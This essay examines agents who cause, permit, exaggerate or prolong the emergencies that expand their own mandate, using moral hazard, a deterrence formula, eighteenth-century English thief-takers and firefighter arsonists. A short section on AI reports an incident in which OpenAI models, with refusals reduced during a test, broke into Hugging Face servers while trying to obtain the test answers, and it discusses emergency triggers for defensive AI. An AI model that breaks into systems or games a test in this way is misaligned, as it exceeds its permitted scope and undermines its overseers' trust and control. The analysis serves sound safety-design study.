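# Agents who create the conditions that expand their own mandate: precedents, safeguards and triggers for AI

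## How an agent can gain from the emergency it is meant to handle

A plant manager earned his workers' gratitude by spreading false rumors of layoffs and then telling them he had saved their jobs. ABA Journal's *New Management Problem* repeats the story from the Wall Street Journal in a single sentence.

Many people and organizations gain money, powers or freedom of action when something goes wrong, and also have some control over whether it does. Economists call someone who acts on behalf of another party an *agent*, and the other party the *principal*. The principal cannot see everything the agent does, and most of the problem would disappear if it could. The agent's *mandate* is whatever the principal pays, permits or empowers the agent to do.

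An apartment building's night caretaker, for example, might earn ordinary pay and stay out of the apartments on most nights. If a pipe bursts, his contract gives him double pay and a master key. The burst pipe is the *trigger condition*, the state of the world that expands his mandate. The *trigger* is the rule in the contract, which must specify which condition counts, who declares that it holds, and what the declaration gives him. Here, the caretaker makes the declaration himself while nobody else is awake.

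### Four routes to a trigger

The caretaker can **cause** the condition by loosening a pipe joint. Niels Högel, a German nurse, injected patients with heart drugs to bring on heart failure. DW reports that he wanted to impress colleagues with his life-saving skills, and a court jailed him for life in 2015. Some firefighters light the fires that they then put out. Causing the condition is usually a crime because acts such as flooding an apartment or poisoning a patient are illegal whatever the motive. Office cases are often not criminal. The ABA Journal also mentions an employee who told each of two colleagues that the other was undermining her, then called a meeting with their boss to improve their collaboration. The two women compared notes and realized what he had done.

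A caretaker can also **permit** an emergency, by hearing a drip at midnight and leaving it alone. According to the library abstract of the Wall Street Journal's *Munchausen at Work* (2008), some employees hold back help or key information and then step in to solve the problem, a habit common among executives who have a named successor and do not want to give up control. Criminal law mostly punishes a failure to act only where the person had a legal duty to act, so a caretaker who ignores a drip has probably only broken his contract. He may not have decided to ignore it, since people attend less closely to problems that will not harm them.

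He **exaggerates** when he reports a damp patch as a burst pipe. If he knows better and collects the double pay, that is fraud. But he might believe his report, because the light is bad, he has seen what a real leak can do, and nobody will blame him for caution. *Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether or not on purpose. It matters that the term covers both cases, because an outsider can rarely tell which it was. Nathan Bennett, the business professor who named this family of workplace behavior "Munchausen at work" (after the disorder in which people feign illness or induce it in others), includes milder forms too. His examples, as summarized in We Are the Practitioners' *Munchausen in the Workplace*, include embellishing a real problem and exaggerating the potential for a future one. A predicted crisis is the safest kind to exaggerate because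 there is nothing yet to inspect.

Finally, he can **prolong** the work on a real leak by running the dryers all weekend when two hours would do. This is fraud if he bills for work he knows is useless, but not if he honestly prefers to be thorough. An inquiry into who started the leak will clear him, because nobody did. *Munchausen syndrome by proxy* (2017) proposes a similar pattern in whole organizations, where leaders perpetuate cycles of illness and therapy. The article offers a metaphor and a conceptual model of how prolonging could work, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

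Reliable estimates of how often this behavior occurs are hard to find. CBS News' *Identifying the Munchausen Employee* quotes Bennett's view that it is infrequent but that most experienced managers have encountered it. Those managers are recalling employees they caught, so their accounts leave out the ones who went undetected and were presumably promoted.

### Moral hazard and fraud

Economists have an older name for part of this, *moral hazard*, which is the tendency to take more risk or less care when someone else bears part of the loss. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) gives the standard economic version, that insurance against a loss reduces the incentive to prevent it or keep its cost down. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) defines the term more broadly, to include any situation in which people take more risk because someone else would bear the consequences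 of bad luck.

An insured homeowner who grows careless with candles is a case of moral hazard, while one who deliberately sets the curtains on fire and files a claim is committing fraud. The insurers who coined the term "moral hazard" in the nineteenth century did not distinguish between the two. Baker recounts that they saw moral hazard as a mix of bad character and temptation. According to McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, their stock example covered both owners who burned their property and owners who took less care to avoid burning it.

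The economist Mark Pauly objected to this in 1968, arguing that a patient who sees the doctor more often because insurance pays is responding to a lower price. He called that response a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", in a passage that Penn LDI reproduces. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1963 article had started the modern literature, replied that an act can be both perfidious and rational, and gave the example of Judas Iscariot, who profited from his betrayal.

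I think most readers will agree that Arrow was right about that, but Pauly's distinction is more useful to anyone who has to write a trigger. Fraud requires a decision and a deception, so it leaves something for an investigator to find and a court to punish, while slack attention or a habit of seeing the worst leaves very little. A principal who wants less of either has to change what the agent stands to gain.

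McCaffrey also distinguishes *ex ante* moral hazard, which affects how likely the bad event is, from *ex post* moral hazard, which concerns behavior after it has happened, such as using more expensive treatment than an illness needs. Carelessly allowing a leak is an example of *ex ante* moral hazard, and prolonging one is an example of *ex post*. Neither label quite describes the caretaker's position, because a caretaker on double pay may be better off with the leak than without it, while a homeowner insured for 80% of the house's value still hopes there will be no fire.

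### When causing the condition pays

Suppose the agent is weighing up whether to cause the condition on purpose. Let $B$ be the gain from the wider mandate, $c$ the cost of causing the condition, $p$ the chance that somebody traces it back to the agent, and $F$ the penalty if they do. On average the act brings in $B - c - pF$, and leaving things alone brings in nothing. So causing the condition pays when

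$$B > c + pF.$$

Suppose $B = 100$, $c = 5$ and $F = 300$, in whatever units the agent cares about. If $p = 0.2$, then $c + pF = 5 + 60 = 65$, and the agent comes out 35 ahead. If $p = 0.4$, then $c + pF = 5 + 120 = 125$, and the agent loses 25. The agent breaks even at $p = (B - c)/F = 95/300$, or about 0.32.

A penalty three times the size of the gain is therefore not enough to deter an agent if four culprits in five escape. Repeated attempts do not solve the principal's problem either. An agent who faces $p = 0.2$ each time and continues until he is caught will make five attempts on average. He collects $5 \times 95 = 475$ and pays 300 once, which leaves him 175 ahead, so the series can be worthwhile even if he is nearly certain to be caught eventually.

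The formula applies when the agent keeps $B$ even after exposure. If the principal can take it back, the condition becomes $(1 - p)B > c + pF$, and the break-even chance of tracing falls to $95/400$, about 0.24. This makes the act easier to deter, but at $p = 0.2$ the agent still expects to gain from it (80 against 65). Some gains, such as admiration and secrets, are hard to take back.

The size of $B$ also matters a great deal. If $B$ rises to 400 and nothing else changes, the agent profits even if detection is certain, because $c + F$ is only 305. $B$ and $p$ are not always independent, because a wider mandate may give the agent power over the records or the investigators, which lowers $p$.

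Abuse requires a smaller gain to be worthwhile when the agent takes one of the quieter routes. Ignoring a drip takes no effort, looks like bad luck and carries a mild penalty. With $c = 0$, $p = 0.05$ and $F = 100$, any gain above 5 is enough. Permitting and exaggerating are therefore probably more common than outright causing, and leave less evidence. However, the formula only describes an agent who calculates. A caretaker who sincerely mistakes every damp patch for a burst pipe is not comparing $B$ with anything, and raising $F$ may only make him write longer reports about the same false alarms.

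### How a few caused emergencies crowd out the real ones

Even when most agents are honest, the size of the problem depends on how common real emergencies are. Among 1,000 caretakers, for example, 990 might never tamper with a pipe, while the other ten each cause one leak a year.

| Real leaks per year | Caused leaks per year | Share of all triggers that agents caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
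| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 83% |

Every row of the table has the same ten dishonest caretakers, and only the quality of the pipes differs. When the pipes are bad, those ten have little effect on the overall figures. But when the pipes are excellent, a principal who hears that a trigger has fired should suspect the caretaker first, even though 99% of caretakers are honest. Triggers for rare catastrophes resemble the rows near the bottom of the table, where pipes rarely fail on their own.

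When leaks are rare, investigators can examine each one closely, which raises $p$. With twelve leaks a year, a plumber can spend a week inspecting each joint, whereas a thousand would each get only a form and a signature. The investigators have to remember that, in the row with ten real leaks, half of the people they question will have done nothing wrong.

### Missed triggers and false ones

If the principal makes the trigger very hard to fire, a real emergency will go unanswered, but making it easy to fire invites abuse. Every alarm involves some trade-off between misses and false alarms. The trade-off is harder with agents because they respond to the rule, whereas burnt toast does not become more frequent when the owner buys a more sensitive smoke detector.

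Let $q$ be the chance that the trigger fires when the agent has caused the condition. The agent gains from causing it when $qB > c + pF$. With the earlier numbers and $p = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 65, so the agent has an incentive to cause leaks if the trigger always fires ($q = 1$), but not under a stricter rule with $q = 0.6$, where $qB$ is 60. However, at three in the morning a caused leak looks like any other, so a rule that turns away four caused leaks in ten will also turn away about four accidental ones in ten, and those apartments will flood. Relaxing the rule to $q = 0.9$ leaves only about one accidental leak in ten unanswered, but it raises $qB$ to 90, so the agent again gains from loosening joints.

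The other option is to raise $p$, the chance of tracing the emergency to the agent. If inquiries after the event raise it to 0.4, the right-hand side becomes 125 and the trigger can fire every time without making sabotage worthwhile. This seems to me the more promising option in principle, but it works only if the evidence survives the emergency and the agent remains within reach of the penalty. It also doesn't help whoever suffered the first emergency the agent caused.

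Outsiders can exploit a trigger too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1987 work. These are weapons with built-in constraints that let them fire only in response to an attack, which would assure rival states that the United States could not use them to strike first. An operator who wanted to strike first would try to fake evidence of an attack, while an enemy would try to hide a real one so that the weapons stayed locked. Patell and Guest add that each side, when negotiating the criteria, has a reason to push for conditions that it privately knows how to fake. They suggest that simpler constraints may be more reliable, such as preventing a weapon from working outside a fixed area, because the device then has to establish only where it is. However, its location would not show who attacked whom. Active shields are hypothetical,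 and Patell and Guest present them as speculative, but any trigger that an adversary can observe would be open to the same deception from both sides.

### Why the question arises for AI

Developers limit what their AI systems will do, but attackers can ignore those limits. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's servers, which host other people's AI models. When staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, so they turned to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test for which it had reduced their refusals of hacking tasks. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, so the episode illustrates the imbalance between attacker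 and defender, not an agent seeking a wider mandate. One response is to loosen the limits in advance for known defenders, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* does for users the company approves. Another is an emergency trigger, under which a defensive system would work within strict limits and gain permission to exceed them when an unrestricted system attacked. That would put the system, or whoever operates it, in the caretaker's position. It is less clear how far the formula carries over. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how to justify claims that an AI system is safe, builds one type of argument from the same two quantities, the chance of being caught and the penalty if caught, but that argument works only for a system whose preferences give it a reason to avoid the penalty.

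## Thief-takers paid for each conviction in England, 1692 to 1818

From 1692 to 1818 the English government paid private citizens for getting serious criminals convicted. The trigger for payment was a guilty verdict from a jury, whose members got none of the money. This should have been safer than letting the person being paid report whether the trigger had been met, but jurors depended on the accusers for evidence, and some accusers had arranged the crime.

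England had no professional police, so the victim of a robbery usually had to find the robber and take him to court. Many victims did neither, because prosecuting meant paying fees and losing working days, the robber's friends might retaliate, and some people did not want to see anyone hang for theft. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. *Blood money and the bloody code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) lists the offenders added later, including counterfeiters in 1695 and burglars and housebreakers in 1706. From 1720 royal proclamations added £100 for street robberies within five miles of the centre of London, and with some gaps that offer stood until June 1752. While it was in force, convicting a London street robber earned his accusers £140, at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year.

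Judges split each London reward among a median of seven people, and the median share was £8 of a £100 reward or £3 15s. of a £40 one. Nobody had to apply for a reward. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, a £40 reward followed 94.7 per cent of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking. On the Western Circuit, the travelling courts of six south-western counties, the figure was 97.7 per cent. Accusers earned money only from a full conviction, which could carry a death sentence. If the jury convicted on a lesser charge, for instance by finding that a robbery had involved no violence, the defendant was spared a death sentence and his accusers received no reward.

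### Wild and MacDaniel

Thief-takers were private individuals who caught thieves for money and negotiated the return of stolen goods for a fee. They existed before 1692, but the conviction rewards gave them a much larger income. The best known, Jonathan Wild, called himself "Thief-Taker General". Executed Today's *1725* describes how he used his underworld connections to recover stolen property for its owners for a fee, and collected a reward whenever he got a thief convicted. He learned who had stolen what by negotiating these returns, and could then threaten thieves because he could turn in any who displeased him for the reward.

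Wild was responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. Many of them were presumably guilty, and he had let them steal while they were useful to him. By the early 1720s he was also staging crimes and arranging the conviction of innocent men. However, he was hanged for his other trade, returning stolen goods for a fee. Parliament had banned this in 1718 unless the thief was prosecuted, and London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants* records that Wild was executed under that clause in 1725. The rewards for convictions continued as before after his death.

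Between 1730 and 1732 John Waller repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery. He worked alone, and many jurors and judges did not trust him. As a result, several of his cases ended in acquittal, and only one of the few men convicted on his word was hanged.

*The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (Langbein, 1999) reports that Stephen MacDaniel first appeared in the Old Bailey reports in January 1741, when he gave evidence against his former accomplices and shared £80 with seven others. In June 1750 he accused two men of highway robbery. The court acquitted both, but he was still working as a thief-taker four years later. His associate John Berry was active by 1733, when he told the Old Bailey that he had seen two men he knew by reputation going into Marylebone Fields on a Sunday evening. Three-quarters of an hour later, "I was told there had been a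 Robbery, and I said, I thought so." The next day he sought out the victim, who named a suspect. This may have been good detective work, and an honest man telling the jury the same story would have used much the same words.

In January 1754 a porter named Joshua Kidden stood trial for highway robbery. MacDaniel, Berry and others gave evidence against him, the jury convicted him, and he was executed at Tyburn in London. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan* (1755) treats the conviction as wrongful. Later in 1754 MacDaniel and Berry's gang got two young men, Kelly and Ellis, to commit a robbery so that it could arrest them and collect the reward for their conviction, a method that some police stings resemble. This time they were found out. In *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*, Joseph Cox, a high constable in Kent, recounts seizing the gang's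 go-between, a man named Blee, and hiding him where the others could not find him. Cox also describes the jailing of an accomplice, Mary Jones, on a charge of murdering Kidden.

The courts convicted MacDaniel, Berry and two others, James Egan and James Salmon, but did not hang them. London Lives suggests that the authorities wanted to play down the magistrates' role in the affair. The title of a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, gives the gang's total as seventy lives and £1,720. These figures, which work out at about £25 a life, are unreliable.

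Historians disagree about how common this was. Ruth Paley, who studied the thief-takers of MacDaniel's time, believes that corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence of it beyond the famous scandals, and add that no one can now estimate how many thief-takers were corrupt. An estimate is difficult partly because the person with most reason to expose a successful fraud was often hanged, as were about half of those sentenced to death in London between 1730 and 1790. Staged robberies also did not stand out among London's many real ones.

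### Effects on ordinary prosecutions

Most people who received the rewards were not thief-takers. Of 485 recipients at the Old Bailey between 1728 and 1733, 91.5 per cent appeared in the surviving records of only one court session. Some recipients were victims of the crimes, such as John Stout. In 1729 two robbers tied his hands and threw him into a ditch. He got free, chased them shouting "stop thief", and stayed with one of them until a magistrate had examined the man. Stout later received £60 of the £200 paid for convicting the pair.

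To measure the wider effect, Clayton and Shoemaker examined records of 2,251 rewards and identified 588 people who had received a share. Most of the records came from Treasury books for three five-year periods between 1727 and 1784, all times of alarm about crime. Where the records allowed, they linked the payments to trials at the Old Bailey and on the Western Circuit. They also counted how many people the Old Bailey tried for highway robbery when the £100 reward was on offer and when it was not.

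| Period | £100 reward on offer | Highway-robbery defendants per session |
|---|---|---|
| January 1715 to January 1720 | No | 2.5 |
| March 1720 to July 1727 | Yes | 4.0 |
| August 1727 to February 1728 | No | 2.4 |
| May 1728 to May 1745 | Yes | 5.0 |
| July 1745 to January 1749 | No | 2.2 |
| February 1749 to May 1750 | Yes | 10.9 |
| July to December 1750 | No | 11.3 |
| January 1751 to June 1752 | Yes | 5.6 |
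| July 1752 to December 1756 | No | 3.3 |

Overall, the court tried 5.0 defendants per session with the reward and 3.0 without it, an increase of more than two-thirds. But the government issued the proclamations when it thought robbery was rising, so the increase may partly reflect a rise in the number of robbers. Clayton and Shoemaker acknowledge that nobody knows how many robberies took place or what share of them reached court. In the second half of 1750, the offer lapsed during a panic about crimes by returning soldiers, yet prosecutions stayed as high as before, which counts against the reward explanation. The dip in prosecutions in 1727–28 fits that explanation, but it covers only five sessions, and the 1750 period covers only four.

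From 1720 to 1751, juries also found a larger share of defendants guilty of the full offence in highway-robbery cases (52.8 per cent) than across all offences at the Old Bailey (32.6 per cent). Pickpockets and shoplifters, whose accusers got no £40 reward, received full verdicts only about a tenth of the time between 1720 and 1790. But when partial verdicts are included, juries in those years convicted 74 per cent of accused shoplifters and only 55 per cent of accused highway robbers. The rewards do not seem to have persuaded juries to convict more people, but they may have made the crimes seem more serious, because accusers had a reason to dwell on the threats and violence. Clayton and Shoemaker think some prosecutors exaggerated in this way to turn ordinary thefts into highway robberies.

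Jurors may have feared highwaymen more than shoplifters. On the Western Circuit, where the extra £100 was never available, juries fully convicted 52.3 per cent of highway-robbery defendants between 1748 and 1752, almost exactly the London rate. The same juries gave full verdicts for burglary and housebreaking about as often as for unrewarded thefts, even though convictions for burglary and housebreaking earned the same £40 reward. The evidence that the money changed prosecutors' behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed verdicts.

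### Attempts to keep the accusers honest

The Treasury first tried openness, ordering judges to divide the rewards in public at the end of each court session so that everyone could see who was profiting. But judges were short of time and often signed a list from the clerk, who had often copied it from an agreement among the prosecutors. The judge Dudley Ryder described this in his diary in 1754, the year of the MacDaniel scandal. Even a careful division would have shown only who got the money, not whether the robbery was real. Splitting the reward seven ways reduced what a lone liar could gain, but a gang that supplied several of the witnesses could collect several of the shares.

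Defence lawyers were a more serious check. English judges had long barred lawyers from helping people accused of felonies, except on points of law, on the theory that the judge would look after the defendant. In the 1730s they began to let defence counsel question witnesses. Langbein attributes the change to solicitors increasingly preparing the prosecution's case and to the reward statutes, which had made false accusation profitable. Counsel could now ask witnesses about the reward in front of the jury. In a counterfeiting trial of 1743 a lawyer asked a witness, "Do you expect part of the Reward?" The jury convicted anyway, but recommended mercy because of the principal witnesses' bad characters. In 1744 another lawyer put similar questions to a woman who said she had been robbed, and to her husband. Both denied that they were after the reward, and the defendant was sentenced to death. In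 a trial in the 1780s the barrister William Garrow asked a thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?" and the defendants went free.

In the 1740s the Old Bailey also began to require independent support for the evidence of an accomplice, who could escape prosecution and share in the reward by testifying against his friends. These safeguards did not save Kidden. Few defendants had counsel, and until 1836 a defence lawyer in a felony trial could not address the jury, so he could discredit a witness but not explain how the whole story might have been invented. Cross-examination also works best on a witness like Waller, whose testimony has no other support.

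The government let the £100 reward lapse for good in 1752, amid complaints that such rewards encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict. This cut the gain $B$ in the earlier formula from £140 to £40. Kidden's trial came a year and a half later, so £40 was evidently still enough to tempt people who thought they would not be caught.

Another approach was to give thief-takers a regular income. In 1749 Henry Fielding, the novelist and Bow Street magistrate, gathered a small group of men to pursue robbers. According to the historian J. M. Beattie, Fielding struggled to keep them together because rewards came too irregularly to live on. From 1754 the government gave the Bow Street office £200 a year for policing, rising to £600 by the 1760s. The office spent part of this on retainers for six or eight officers, later known as the Bow Street runners. Many stayed for years and became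 skilled.

A retainer gives an officer something to lose if he is caught lying, which raises the penalty $F$. It doesn't change $B$ if he can still collect rewards for convictions, as the runners could. Fielding's plan depended on those rewards. He petitioned for them to go only to those who made the arrest, which would have favored his own men, but the Attorney General refused. Other London magistrates set up similar offices from 1763, but their thief-takers had no pay apart from the rewards. In a 1786 trial, the judge complained that a runner from one of these offices had "strained the evidence", in particular by swearing to an escape attempt that other witnesses disproved. An Act of 1792 gave constables salaries and put them under closer judicial supervision. London Lives treats this as the end of the independent thief-taker, but constables could still collect the £40 rewards on top of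 their salaries for another 26 years.

Parliament had meanwhile begun to help victims pay for prosecutions in a way that gave them much less reason to lie. In the 1750s it let judges repay the costs of a felony prosecution that ended in conviction, and in 1778 it extended this to acquittals. Victims who were repaid either way could afford to go to court and had no financial reason to care about the verdict. By 1800 about two-thirds of prosecutors were receiving something toward their costs.

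### Why the rewards lasted until 1818

Parliament abolished the automatic rewards in 1818, 64 years after the MacDaniel scandal. Its reasons were complaints about perjury and reluctant juries that people had already made in 1752, so ignorance does not explain the delay. The rewards cost an average of almost £9,280 a year between 1775 and 1816, more than fifteen times what the government was giving Bow Street for policing in the 1760s. The scandal did not slow the payments. The country paid about 117 of the £40 rewards a year in Clayton and Shoemaker's first two sample periods and about 300 a year in 1780–1784.

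The rewards probably lasted because magistrates wanted men who would pursue robbers and, for decades, had little other money to pay them. Ending the rewards would have meant losing the honest thief-takers along with the corrupt ones. Ministers could also cite the convictions as proof that the system worked, though false convictions could not be told apart from true ones in those figures.

Opinion turned against the rewards mostly because of the hangings. Between 1783 and 1787 London executed 231 people for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, more than two-thirds of all its executions. In that decade people began commonly calling the rewards "blood money". In 1816 John Townshend, a Bow Street officer with more than thirty years' experience at the Old Bailey, told a parliamentary committee that officers were "dangerous creatures" because they could often sway a doubtful case toward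 conviction and stood to profit from it.

The number of Old Bailey prosecutions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking rose slightly after the rewards were abolished in 1818, because trials of every kind were increasing after the Napoleonic wars. But their share of all trials there fell from 10.5 per cent in the ten years before abolition to 6.8 per cent in the ten years after. The fall could mean that victims of real robberies were again choosing not to prosecute, or that accusers had stopped describing ordinary thefts as robberies, but the trial figures do not show which.

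## Firefighters who set fires

Nobody has counted the American firefighters who set fires. National databases record arson but not the arsonist's occupation. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003), a proper count could include only cases that ended in a guilty verdict or a confession, which can take years. The usual figure is about 100 arrests a year, among more than a million firefighters. The National Volunteer Fire Council inferred it from media reports. The council's own *Firefighter Arson* gives the figure as "likely over 100", but its announcement of its *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) omits "likely". Matt Hinds-Aldrich, a fire-science professor who has studied the subject for years, also puts the number at about 100, FireRescue1 reported. The earliest case he found dates from 1853.

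Police in New South Wales, Australia, investigated about 1,500 suspicious fires between 2001 and 2004 and charged 50 people. The Australian Institute of Criminology reports that 11 of the 50 (22%) were volunteer firefighters, from a rural fire service with 69,000 members. Police therefore charged about one member in 6,300. The 22% figure may overstate firefighters' share of arsonists, because most of the fires probably never led to a charge and firefighters may be easier to catch, since they tend to turn up at the scene.

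The FBI conducted the best-known study of motives in the early 1990s. It examined 25 cases from seven US states and one Canadian province, involving 75 firefighters who had set 182 fires. The leading motive was excitement, especially among young firefighters who wanted to use their training and look like heroes. Offenders had typically been in their departments for less than three years.

Twenty-five cases are too few to establish how common each motive is nationally, and the study leaves out anyone careful enough to avoid being caught. Motives are also hard to separate, because arsonists who talked to investigators often gave a main reason and several lesser ones. The finding that most offenders worked alone needs care too, because most cases could involve a single person even if most of the firefighters acted in groups. If 13 of the 25 cases involved one person each, the other 12 would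 account for 62 of the 75 firefighters.

### Fires set for wages

Leonard Gregg was a part-time firefighter on the Fort Apache reservation in Arizona, where the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs paid him $8 an hour when it needed him. The Los Angeles Times' *A Hard Life but Good Job, Then Arrest* reported 62% unemployment there and a median household income of $18,903. A local firefighter could earn $15,000 to $20,000 that summer.

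On June 18, 2002, Gregg lit a fire near his home town. Crews put it out after it had burned about an acre, and nobody called him in to fight it, so he lit another. The Associated Press' *Ex-Firefighter Gets 10 Years in Arizona Blaze* (2004) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Gregg realized the second fire "needed to be of greater magnitude to require more firefighters". The second fire merged with one that a lost woman had lit to attract a helicopter. Together they burned 469,000 acres, destroyed hundreds of homes and forced 30,000 people to leave. Gregg pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, the maximum, and ordered him to pay $27 million.

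Small fires did not bring in the part-timers, and according to the prosecutor, that is why the second fire was worse than the first. A threshold like this stops an agent from profiting from trivial incidents, but an agent who can choose the size of the incident may respond by causing a bigger one.

The $27 million was mostly symbolic, since at $8 an hour Gregg would have needed more than 1,600 years of full-time work to pay it. The penalty $F$ in the earlier formula can't exceed what the agent has to lose, however much damage he does. Gregg also may not have been calculating very carefully. He also told investigators that he had acted in a rage at drunken relatives. Firefighting offered him more than wages, too, because people on the reservation cheered fire crews as they marched in parades.

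The Sicilian case seems to have been more about money. At Santa Croce Camerina, in the province of Ragusa, volunteer firefighters worked in four shifts and, according to ANSA, earned about 10 euros an hour, but only while out on a call. In August 2017 the Italian state police accused all 15 members of one squad of inventing work between 2013 and 2015. The squad had gone out 120 times in a period when another squad went out 40 times.

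Police said squad members phoned in false reports, had relatives and friends do so, or set fire to trash containers and fields, usually with fireworks. Larger fires paid more because they took longer to put out. The false reports often concerned stray animals. These suited the scheme because an animal could have wandered off before the crew arrived, and the crew did not have to account for any water.

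Other volunteers knew the squad was unusually busy. Some resented it and others wanted to join. The Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa* credits fire service staff with noticing from their own records how busy the squad was, and in May 2015 the provincial fire command took its suspicions to the police. Detectives then found that some emergency calls had come from the squad's cell phones, and that callers had used the same phone number to report emergencies under several names. GPS trackers showed the squad leader's car at the sites of fires a few minutes before the emergency calls came in.

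According to the police, nearly all the men admitted their part under questioning. A judge placed the leader under house arrest and left the other 14 free, partly because their alleged offenses were by then two years old. Beswick's *Italian firefighters arrested on suspicion of arson* reported 15 arrests, but the police announced only one. The police account predates any trial, so the charges in it are allegations.

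### Fires set for a grant or for admiration

*Scheme to Get Grant Leads to Arrest of Fire Chief, Firefighters* (Nicol, 2025) reports that Jacob King, the fire chief in Ramer, Tennessee, allegedly told two of his firefighters to set fields alight in the area their department covered. More calls could have improved the department's chances of winning a grant. Prosecutors charged King with conspiracy and facilitating arson, and the two firefighters with arson and vandalism.

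A chief in this position need not take any money for himself, and he might well persuade himself that a new truck will make the town safer. His scheme would also be harder to spot than the one in Sicily. A paymaster who expects 40 call-outs and sees 120 has a reason to ask questions, but a grant-maker may take the same figures as evidence that the department badly needs money.

Recognition is harder to prove as a motive than pay because there are no payroll records to check. In June 2026, police in Pennsylvania arrested Justin Sholly, a volunteer firefighter, over three fires. Shapiro (2026), in *Volunteer firefighter arrested for allegedly setting fires, responding to them*, cites court documents saying that he admitted setting all three and went to two of them with his fire company. He had not yet entered a plea. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Volunteer firefighter in northern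 Montco intentionally set fires he later fought*, he told police he set one of the fires to get revenge on a former boss, who lived on the property. Responding to a fire they set is therefore weak evidence that firefighters wanted recognition, since some may go only because staying away would look odd.

Benjamin Cunha's case is better evidence. Cunha, a former seasonal firefighter for California's state fire agency, admitted setting at least 30 wildland fires in the summers of 2006 and 2007. He said he set them out of boredom, to earn overtime pay and to impress his peers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, *Former Firefighter Sentenced to Five Years in Prison for Wildland Arson Fire*, 2016).

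The U.S. Fire Administration collected other examples. One North Carolina firefighter set fire to an occupied house and then returned to rescue the family. Another had called in every fire he was charged with setting, and explained, "I just like to put the fire out." In Hamilton County, Tennessee, a former volunteer wanted to rejoin, but the chief was reluctant. The former volunteer and six other volunteers planned to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and win back the chief's confidence. The fire trapped him inside while he was lighting it, and he died.

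### Screening recruits

Most firefighter arsonists started setting fires only after they joined, according to *Arsonists Among Us*, from the International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC), so screening applicants would miss them. South Carolina and New York passed laws requiring firefighters to register, and many departments run criminal background checks. These measures can catch someone with a record, such as the Tennessee prison guard and volunteer firefighter who pleaded guilty to arson, went to prison, and burned a car dealership after his release.

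Background checks are more useful when a firefighter applies to a second department than when he applies to his first. After the fire department in Henagar, Alabama, dismissed a volunteer who was later accused of setting several fires, another department hired him. The IAFC advises chiefs to phone an applicant's previous department and ask specifically about fire-setting. Courts can also keep offenders out of the fire service. The New Hampshire Union Leader's *New Hampshire Firefighter Admits to Setting Fires in Rockingham County* (2026) reports that a judge barred a convicted firefighter from joining any fire or emergency service and that state officials sought to revoke his certificates.

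The FBI and the South Carolina Forestry Commission both profiled the typical offender as a white man between 17 and his mid-twenties, from an unstable home, with poor social skills and a low-paid job. Officers at both agencies thought the profiles remarkably accurate for most known cases, but a screening test must also be judged by how many innocent people fit it. Suppose that a profile fits one firefighter in 20, or 50,000 people, including all 100 whom police arrest in a year. Then 99.8% of the people it picks out will not be arrested that year. Volunteers staff most American departments, and a chief who turned away everyone who fit the profile would lose a lot of them.

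### South Carolina's falling arrests

At first sight, awareness training has a more impressive record. Recruits learn that arson is a felony, which some younger ones apparently don't know, and that their colleagues will report them. South Carolina's Forestry Commission held a statewide teleconference on firefighter arson in 1996, and the state's arson investigators then offered training to any department that asked. The U.S. Fire Administration reports that 47 firefighters were arrested in 1994, 30 in 1995 and three in 1996, and describes the programs as a widely praised success.

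The timing weakens that explanation. Arrests fell by 17 between 1994 and 1995, before the teleconference, and the training could have affected only part of 1996.

The figure of 47 is also ambiguous. The Commission began looking into the problem in 1993 and found that at least 33 volunteers had been charged in the state. In 1994 it reported that the number had "climbed upwards to 47". If that was a running total, only about 14 of the arrests were new, and arrests then rose to 30 in 1995 before they fell. If it was a yearly figure, it may include arrests for old fires that investigators solved once they started looking.

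Small numbers also vary by chance, particularly here, because many of the South Carolina cases involved several firefighters from a single department. Two or three fewer groups could account for much of a year's decline. Arrests could also fall without fires falling, because a firefighter who has been taught how investigators catch arsonists might become more careful rather than stop. The drop to three is large enough that the training may have helped, but a fair test would need a count of suspicious fires and a comparison with departments that had not yet received the training.

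### Counting call-outs

The Ragusa squad was discovered because it had far more call-outs than the other shifts. The shifts were unusually easy to compare because they worked from the same station and should have had roughly the same number of emergencies. If a squad expects 40 call-outs, chance will typically move the total by about six in either direction, so it is very unlikely to explain a total of 120.

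A squad that set fewer fires would have been much harder to detect. Three extra fires would have raised the total from 40 to 43, which nobody would notice, and Gregg needed only two fires in one day. Comparing shifts also fails when the chief or everyone at the station is involved. Investigators must then compare the department with its own past or with its neighbors, and a dry summer or a local teenager setting fires could explain any difference.

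The type of fire therefore matters as well as the number. The FBI research suggested watching for a sudden rise in nuisance fires, such as burning dumpsters and brush, in the area where a company is the first to respond. The IAFC recommends establishing the cause of every fire, looking for patterns in time and place, and then checking who was on the scene. This is tedious work for a small volunteer department, and nuisance fires rarely get much investigation.

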